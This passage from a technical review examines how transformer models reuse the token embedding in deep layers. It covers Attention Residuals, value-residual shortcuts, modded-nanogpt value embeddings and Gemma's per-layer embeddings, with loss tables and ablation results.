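A causal model can therefore keep using the embedding in deep layers and still remove it before the output. In DenseFormer, by contrast, the negative weights and falling cosine begin some layers before the end. Its mixture is both the next layer's input and the state that carries the prediction forward, so the same weights have to suit both uses. Attention Residuals gives each step a separate mixture. Xiao and colleagues went further and gave each layer's queries, keys, values and carried state their own fixed weights, which lowered perplexity from 11.44 to 11.27. This fits the idea that one shared mixture is a compromise, but they didn't report how much of the embedding each stream received.

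Measuring the cosine between the embedding and each step's full input in an Attention Residuals model would make the comparison direct.

### Flat weights from overlapping states

Later work shows how much the learned weights can depend on what the model sums. In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) trained a version of Attention Residuals that mixes hidden states, whereas the Kimi Team's equations mix separate outputs. In the deep layers of a 28-layer model, the largest weight fell to about 0.2. Neighbouring hidden states share most of their content, so after normalisation their keys and scores are nearly the same. When the model instead mixed the changes that each layer makes, the largest weight stayed around 0.6.

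At about 1 billion parameters, the version that mixes hidden states had a perplexity of 31.76, worse than the standard transformer's 29.70. The version that mixes the layers' separate changes reached 29.13. The models were trained on only about 330 million tokens, and the better version also adds its mixture to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the choice of sources may not explain the whole gap. The poor result for hidden states is not evidence against the Kimi Team's own design. DenseFormer mixes hidden states successfully, perhaps because its weights can subtract one from another to isolate what a layer added.

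### Weight on the embedding without an effect

Other models also give the embedding a large weight. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) reports the Kimi Team's pattern in a 10B model with four parallel streams. The mixtures before attention are broad and retain the embedding, while those before feed-forward steps concentrate on fewer sources. This pattern is again an average, and the four streams differ in which sources they weight more heavily.

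Balasubramanian (*All Routes Lead to Collapse*, 2026) measured the weights in an open 0.6-billion-parameter model with grouped Attention Residuals. On average, the current group got 0.42 of the weight and the embedding got 0.26. Pushing the current group's weight almost to zero raised the embedding's share to 0.34. Balasubramanian compares the embedding to an attention sink, a token (often the first in the text) that attracts a large share of attention in ordinary transformers. The embedding's weight may overstate its importance if its vector is short, as happened with the last layer of some speech models. Testing this requires the lengths of the source vectors.

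Removing a source tests more directly whether the model uses it. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, ran this test on a 28-layer model of the same size and type. Each of the 200 prompts paired names with words, such as a colour or a shape, and the model had to give the word paired with one of the names. Javadov set the weight of one kind of source to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

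| Source | Weight before attention | Fall when removed there | Weight before feed-forward | Fall when removed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Current group | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| Previous group | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older groups | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |

The embedding has similar weights before attention and feed-forward steps, but removing it before feed-forward steps does about 50 times as much damage as removing it before attention steps. Almost all of the effect comes from the first third of the network. In the middle and last thirds, cutting the direct path from the embedding changed the log-probability by no more than 0.003. So in this model and on this task, the deep layers don't need direct access to the embedding, whatever weight they give it.

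Some damage from removing the embedding in the first four layers is unsurprising, because it is one of only two sources there. But removing it at the attention steps in those layers does little damage, even though they have the same two sources. The result also conflicts with a simple reading of the Kimi Team's heatmaps, where the embedding stands out most before attention.

Javadov describes the sources as hidden states, so they may overlap. If they do, the later layers could still receive the embedding through the other sources after losing the direct path, and the test would not detect that use. The model is also weak at the task, with 54% accuracy on four-choice questions, and the experiment covers only one trained model.

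As a control, Javadov loaded an ordinary transformer into the same code with fixed layer weights that strongly favour the current state. Removing the embedding's direct weight from this model changed the log-probability by 0.001. Adding visible layer weights to a finished model therefore doesn't show how it uses its layers, because it wasn't trained with those weights.

### What the weights leave open about syntax

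Neither Pagliardini and colleagues nor the Kimi Team tested the layers for syntactic content, so the weight on the embedding is as ambiguous here as in ELC-BERT. A drop in that weight could mean the layer has enough grammatical information, or just that the current word is a poor prediction of the next one.

Javadov's task depends mostly on surface content, since the model has to match a name and return the word paired with it. Repeating the removals on subject-verb agreement, with a noun of the opposite number between subject and verb, would show whether grammatical predictions need the embedding at the same depths. Comparing words that have one usual part of speech with ambiguous words like "barks" would then help separate the model's use of a word's default category from its use of the word's context.

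## Experiments that feed the embedding directly into later layers

Learned layer weights show how strongly a model mixes in the embedding, but not whether the model would do worse without it. A more direct test is to add an embedding shortcut to an ordinary transformer, train it from scratch and compare its loss with the original's. Most experiments of this kind add the shortcut to the value vectors in attention.

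The values are the vectors that attention passes between positions, while two other sets, the queries and keys, determine the attention weights. Each layer computes its values by multiplying the normalised hidden states by its value matrix, $W_V$. When the position of "loudly" attends to "barks", it receives the value vector of "barks". In a deep layer, that vector comes from a hidden state that already includes context. In layer 1, the value vector comes from the embedding alone, so it is the same in every sentence.

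### Reusing the first layer's values

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Value Residual Learning*, replaced each later layer's values $V_n$ with $0.5V_1 + 0.5V_n$, where $V_1$ are the first layer's values. In an 8-layer model with 82 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, this lowered the validation loss from 2.739 to 2.712 and perplexity by about 2.7%. They also tried the same mixture on other parts of attention.

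| What later layers take from layer 1 | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary transformer) | 2.739 |
| Half of the attention weights | 2.757 |
| Half of the keys | 2.746 |
| Half of the queries | 2.742 |
| Half of the values | 2.712 |
| Values, in learned proportions | 2.705 |
| All of the values, in layers 6–8 only | 2.696 |

Feeding in the embedding helped only when it was mixed into the values. The last layers benefited most. When a single layer received the mixture, layer 7 gave the largest gain, and adding layer 5 to layers 6–8 reduced the benefit. The model in the last row of the table has three layers with no value matrix of their own, yet it beats the version that mixes both kinds of value in every layer.

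The lower loss shows that the added path helps this design learn to predict text, but not that the ordinary model had lost the token. The token may still be there but be hard for a single value matrix to isolate. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later content dilutes the embedding in the residual sum.

They tested this by mixing the embedding into the whole hidden state with learned weights. When the two weights started equal, the loss rose to 2.781. When the embedding's weight started at zero, the loss fell to 2.722, which fits the dilution idea. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the value path is better, but with the same zero start its loss was higher, at 2.730. Which path gives the lower loss therefore depends on the starting weights.

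In another experiment, they removed the residual connection around layer 1, so that later layers received only what layer 1 had computed, without the embedding added to it. The loss rose from 2.739 to 2.780. An ordinary transformer thus benefits from carrying the embedding forward, though part of the increase could come from harder training, since removing the connection also removes a direct path for the training signal.

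The value path mostly gives each position information about other words. Zhou and colleagues also tried adding each token's first-layer value to the attention result at its own position, without attention weights. The loss was 3.137, compared with 2.712 when the later layer's attention weights distributed the same vectors. The weighted version lets the position of "loudly" receive the first-layer value of "barks". It gives the position of "barks" much less information about its own word, except where a head attends to its own position.

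In *Improving Model Representation and Reducing KV Cache via Skip Connections with First Value Heads*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced half of the value heads in every layer after the first with heads from layer 1. Their model, SkipV1Former, has about 4% fewer parameters than the standard one, and its loss was lower at all five sizes of Llama-style model they trained. The loss fell by 0.045 at 60 million parameters and by 0.012 at both 1 billion and 3 billion, so the method may matter less in large models. Reusing the second layer's values brought only a marginal gain. Halving the value heads without replacing them made the model much worse.

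Wu and colleagues offer a theory of why the first layer is special. Early layers often copy a neighbouring token's content into the current position, and if the hidden state is too small to hold both tokens, it loses some of each. Reusing the first layer's values in later layers restores the uncompressed content. Wu and colleagues prove that this lowers the error of a two-layer attention-only model on linear regression. The proof assumes both the copying and a hidden state that is too small, so it does not show that real language models lose information this way.

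### Values without any context

If the last layers do well with first-layer values alone, their values may not need context at all. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 12-layer model with 135 million parameters. Every version was trained with the same amount of compute, enough to train the ordinary model on about 2 billion tokens.

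The experiments used two context-free sources. One is $V_1$, which all the changed layers share. The other is $x_0W_V$, the normalised embedding $x_0$ multiplied by each layer's own value matrix. In the substitutive variants, the context-free vector replaces the ordinary value $V$. In the additive variants, the layer uses a weighted sum of that vector and $V$. The loss is measured in bits per byte of text.

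| Value vector in the changed layers | Changed layers | Coefficients | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V$ (ordinary transformer) | none | – | 0.854 |
| $V$ | last 4 | learned | 0.858 |
| $V_1$ | all 12 | fixed at 1 | 0.872 |
| $V_1$ | every second | learned | 0.851 |
| $V_1$ | last 4 | fixed at 1 | 0.849 |
| $V_1$ | last 4 | learned | 0.847 |
| $x_0W_V$ | every second | learned | 0.849 |
| $x_0W_V$ | last 4 | fixed at 1 | 0.847 |
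| $x_0W_V$ | last 4 | learned | 0.845 |
| $V + V_1$ | last 4 | fixed at 0.5 | 0.849 |
| $V + V_1$ | last 4 | learned | 0.848 |
| $V + x_0W_V$ | last 4 | fixed at 0.5 | 0.848 |
| $V + x_0W_V$ | last 4 | learned | 0.845 |

Replacing the values in the last four layers with $x_0W_V$ lowered the loss by 0.009, and adding the ordinary values back didn't lower it further. The learned coefficient can't explain this gain by itself, because applying one to the ordinary values raised the loss. The table has one result per variant and no spread across random seeds, so differences of 0.001 or 0.002 may be noise.

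The learned coefficients are consistent with the losses. In the substitutive variants, the coefficient of the context-free value stayed above 2 in all four layers and exceeded 10 in the last. When the ordinary value was the only source, its coefficient went towards zero or below. In the additive variants, the context-free part had a much larger coefficient than the ordinary part, with a magnitude above 10 in the last layer, and the ordinary part's coefficient went towards zero in several layers.

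These coefficients are easier to compare than most layer weights, because both parts of $V + x_0W_V$ start from vectors normalised to the same size and go through the same matrix. The parts still overlap, since the hidden state contains the embedding. The matrix may also stretch one more than the other. The main evidence is that the model predicts just as well without the context-dependent part.

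He and colleagues conclude that the substitution helps deep layers but not shallow ones. Replacing the values in all 12 layers raised the loss to 0.872, and changing every second layer worked less well than changing the last four. But these variants also differ in how many layers they change, and none changes only the first four. Zhou and colleagues' single-layer tests, which favoured layer 7 of 8, give the conclusion some independent support.

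Even when the values are context-free, the queries and keys in the last layers still come from the full hidden state. In "The dog near the gate barks", a deep head could use the sentence's structure to find the subject, then fetch little more than the identity of "dog" from its embedding. This would explain why shortcuts help values but not queries or keys. Neither team examined which words the heads select, so this explanation is a guess.

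He and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons on a 24-layer model with 780 million parameters, trained on about 8 billion tokens. The benchmark score is an average over 21 tests, scaled so that random guessing scores zero.

| Values in the 24-layer model | Loss | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.722 | 0.260 |
| $V_1$ in every layer | 0.741 | 0.210 |
| $V_1$ in the last third | 0.718 | 0.242 |
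| $x_0W_V$ in the last third | 0.719 | 0.259 |
| Separate lookup tables in the last third | 0.714 | 0.272 |

Both simple shortcuts in the last third lowered the loss, but neither raised the benchmark score. Only the last version, which he and his colleagues call Bank of Values, improved both. It gives each of the last eight layers its own table with a value vector for every token in the vocabulary. They say that $x_0W_V$ is equally expressive and suggest that the tables do better partly because they need less computation per token, which allows training on more text. But a table can give each token any vector in each layer, whereas $x_0W_V$ can only transform the same embedding in every layer. With 32,768 tokens and vectors of 1,536 numbers, the eight tables hold about 400 million numbers, compared with 19 million in the matrices they replace.

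### Weights on the embedding in modded-nanogpt

The public modded-nanogpt project is a contest to train a GPT-2-style model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Its medium-sized model has 16 layers, and each layer begins by mixing the normalised embedding $x_0$ into the hidden state $x$:

$$x \leftarrow a_l x + b_l x_0.$$

In August 2025, a contributor who writes as snimu measured these weights over one training run. The embedding had its largest share of the weight in the last layer, although snimu gives that share as almost 80% in one place and about 50% in another. Layer 15 was the only other layer where the embedding's weight ended up larger than the hidden state's. In layers 9 and 16, the hidden state's weight became negative late in training.

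While that weight was near zero, layer 16 worked almost entirely from embeddings, yet snimu saw no spike in the validation loss. A short spike could have gone unnoticed, since the project's later runs measured this loss only every 125 steps. The 80% is a share of the weights, though the post treats it as a share of the input. The hidden state isn't rescaled before the mixing, so its vector may be much longer than the embedding's, and snimu did not measure its length.

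Nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's code for training small chat models, also mixes the embedding into every layer, but it starts training with the opposite pattern. According to Wang (2026), it now initializes the embedding's weight at 0.20 in the first layer, declining to 0.05 in the last, which worked better than starting at zero. Training may reverse this order. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, reports that the mixing lowered the loss at every model size, by 0.003 to 0.01 bits per byte.

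The embedding may also hold more than token identity. snimu (2025), in *Add additional input embedding*, gave the 16-layer model a second embedding table and mixed both embeddings into every layer, which cut the required training from 5,820 steps to 5,690. In at least some runs, the output layer turned the first embedding into a guess at the next token and the second into variants and synonyms of the current token, such as "agent" and "Agent". A late layer with a large weight on the first embedding could therefore be using its prediction of the next token rather than the current token's identity.

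### Value embeddings

The 16-layer model has a second kind of embedding shortcut. Separate lookup tables, called value embeddings, give each token an extra vector that the model adds to the token's ordinary values in the first three and last three layers. Each table serves one early layer and one late layer. In the August run, these vectors received about 10% of the weight in layers 1 to 3, 25% in layers 14 and 15, and 45% in layer 16.

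Removing value embeddings from any single layer that had them made the loss worse, although their small weights in the early layers had led snimu to expect that the model could do without them there. The most harmful removal was in layer 3, where their weight was only about 10%. Moving the early value embeddings up by one or two layers also made the loss worse. Most of these results came from single runs, so the ranking of layers by harm is uncertain, but the weights were clearly a poor guide to which value embeddings the model could do without.

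These results are consistent with He and colleagues' finding about shallow layers. Value embeddings add a context-free vector to the ordinary value vector, while the substitution removes the ordinary vector. An early layer may benefit from extra information about the token and still need context in its values.

The evidence for adding more tables is stronger. With five tables, the model reached the target loss about 21 seconds sooner than with three, in training runs of roughly 24 minutes. These times are averages over 37 runs with five tables and 28 with three. Adding tables beyond five generally kept lowering the loss at a given training step, but each step took longer, so the model did not reach the target any sooner.

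### Subtracting an earlier layer before the output

In October 2025, snimu set a new record by letting the model mix the output of an earlier layer into its final state. The weights started at 1 for layer 16 and 0 for layer 12. Averaged over 22 runs, they ended at

$$0.802 \, \text{Norm}(h_{16}) - 0.279 \, \text{Norm}(h_{12}).$$

The model subtracts part of layer 12 just before it makes its prediction. This added only two parameters and reduced the required training from 5,590 steps to 5,550. Larry Dial, another contributor, proposed that the subtraction lets layer 12 write content that is useful only to later layers. Without it, the residual sum would carry that content to the output, where it could disturb the prediction.

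Several tests fit this explanation. When snimu passed layer 12's output through a function that distorts it, making exact subtraction impossible, the advantage disappeared. Adding a new matrix to process the distorted output only brought the loss back to that of the original model. Blocking the training signal through the new connection also removed the benefit, but this result is ambiguous. It could mean either that layer 12 has to adapt to being subtracted or that it has to learn to contribute to the prediction. When the model could draw on several earlier layers, the average weight on layer 12 became positive, so the subtraction depends on which other connections are available.

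Layer 12's output contains some of the embedding, but subtracting that output also removes much else. A more direct test added the embedding to the final state with a learned weight. This raised the loss, even though mixing the embedding into the layers' inputs had lowered it. The result agrees with *Hyper-Connections*, where the embedding reached most layers' inputs but not the final state, and with DenseFormer, where the embedding's late weights were negative. Since the learned weight could have been zero, the higher loss must come from how the extra path affects training.

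### Extra parameters or easier training

The gains from reusing first-layer values can't come simply from making the model larger, because the reuse adds at most a few parameters per layer. SkipV1Former improves on the ordinary model with fewer parameters, and $x_0W_V$ uses the same matrices as the ordinary model. When snimu applied one value embedding to more and more layers in a follow-up experiment, the loss tended to fall, although the number of embedding tables stayed the same.

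Extra parameters are a more likely explanation where each layer has its own table. The 12-layer nanochat model *d12 optimized 286m seed1*, which has all of the design's additions, has 286 million parameters, while the plain 12-layer version listed with *d16 268m seed4* has 135 million. Tables can also help by storing facts that no single embedding holds. In *New Record*, ClassicLarry (2026) added a table indexed by the current and previous token to the smaller modded-nanogpt model. This table supplies ready-made information about pairs of tokens rather than restoring a lost token. Together with a minor fix, it cut training from 1,765 steps to 1,600 and left the model with more parameters than training tokens.

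Shortcuts may help because they make optimisation easier, and this explanation is harder to rule out. A shortcut carries a training signal directly from deep layers to the embedding or the first value matrix, which may then learn faster. Zhou and colleagues found that their shortcut roughly doubled the size of the signal reaching the first value matrix. They then doubled the learning rate for that matrix, or for the whole first layer, in an ordinary transformer, but neither change helped much. Their shortcut model also beat the ordinary one at all five learning rates they tried.

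Longer training is another check, because a model that only learns faster should lose its lead. A version in which all layers used only $V_1$ led early in training, but the ordinary transformer then overtook it. Bank of Values kept its lead of 0.008 bits per byte when He and colleagues raised the training data from about 8 billion tokens to 100 billion. But the lasting gain could come from the extra capacity of that version's large tables.

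The results of Zhou and colleagues' experiments depended on the starting weights, which also shows that optimisation matters. Snimu likewise found that embedding weights have to start at zero, because otherwise the model learns to bypass its layers and predict almost directly from the embedding.

A shortcut that supplies token identity may help even if the ordinary transformer never lost that identity. The ordinary model uses some directions in its hidden state to carry the token through the layers, and a shortcut could free those directions for other content. Training the same probe for token identity on both models would help distinguish this from real dilution. If the probe recovers the token equally well from the deep layers of both models, the gain doesn't come from restoring a lost token. None of these studies ran that comparison.

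### Shortcuts in released models

Google has used embedding shortcuts in models for phones and laptops since Gemma 3n in 2025. Google's *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* calls them Per-Layer Embeddings and says they let models with 5 and 8 billion parameters run with about as much memory as models with 2 and 4 billion. AI Engineer's *Inside Gemma 4* (2026) confirms that Gemma 4, released the same year, uses them too. The smallest version of Gemma 4, E2B, has 5.1 billion parameters, but only 2.3 billion are outside the embedding tables, according to tikikun's *Gemma 4 E2B & Per-Layer Embeddings (PLE)*.

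In Gemma 4, each token has a small extra vector for every layer. Raschka explains in *per layer embeddings* that the model looks this vector up by token and adds a projection of the ordinary embedding to it. The result depends only on the token, but the hidden state, which depends on the context, controls how much of it the layer adds to the residual sum after the attention and feed-forward steps. This path delivers information about the token to its own position, whereas a value shortcut passes it to other positions.

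These models show that embedding shortcuts are practical outside small experiments. They are weaker evidence that deep layers need the token again, because Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n* presents the technique as a way to save memory. The tables can stay outside the processor's fast memory until the model uses a row. Raschka notes that outsiders have only Google's claim as evidence of the benefit, and suggests comparing E2B with a similar model that lacks the extra embeddings.
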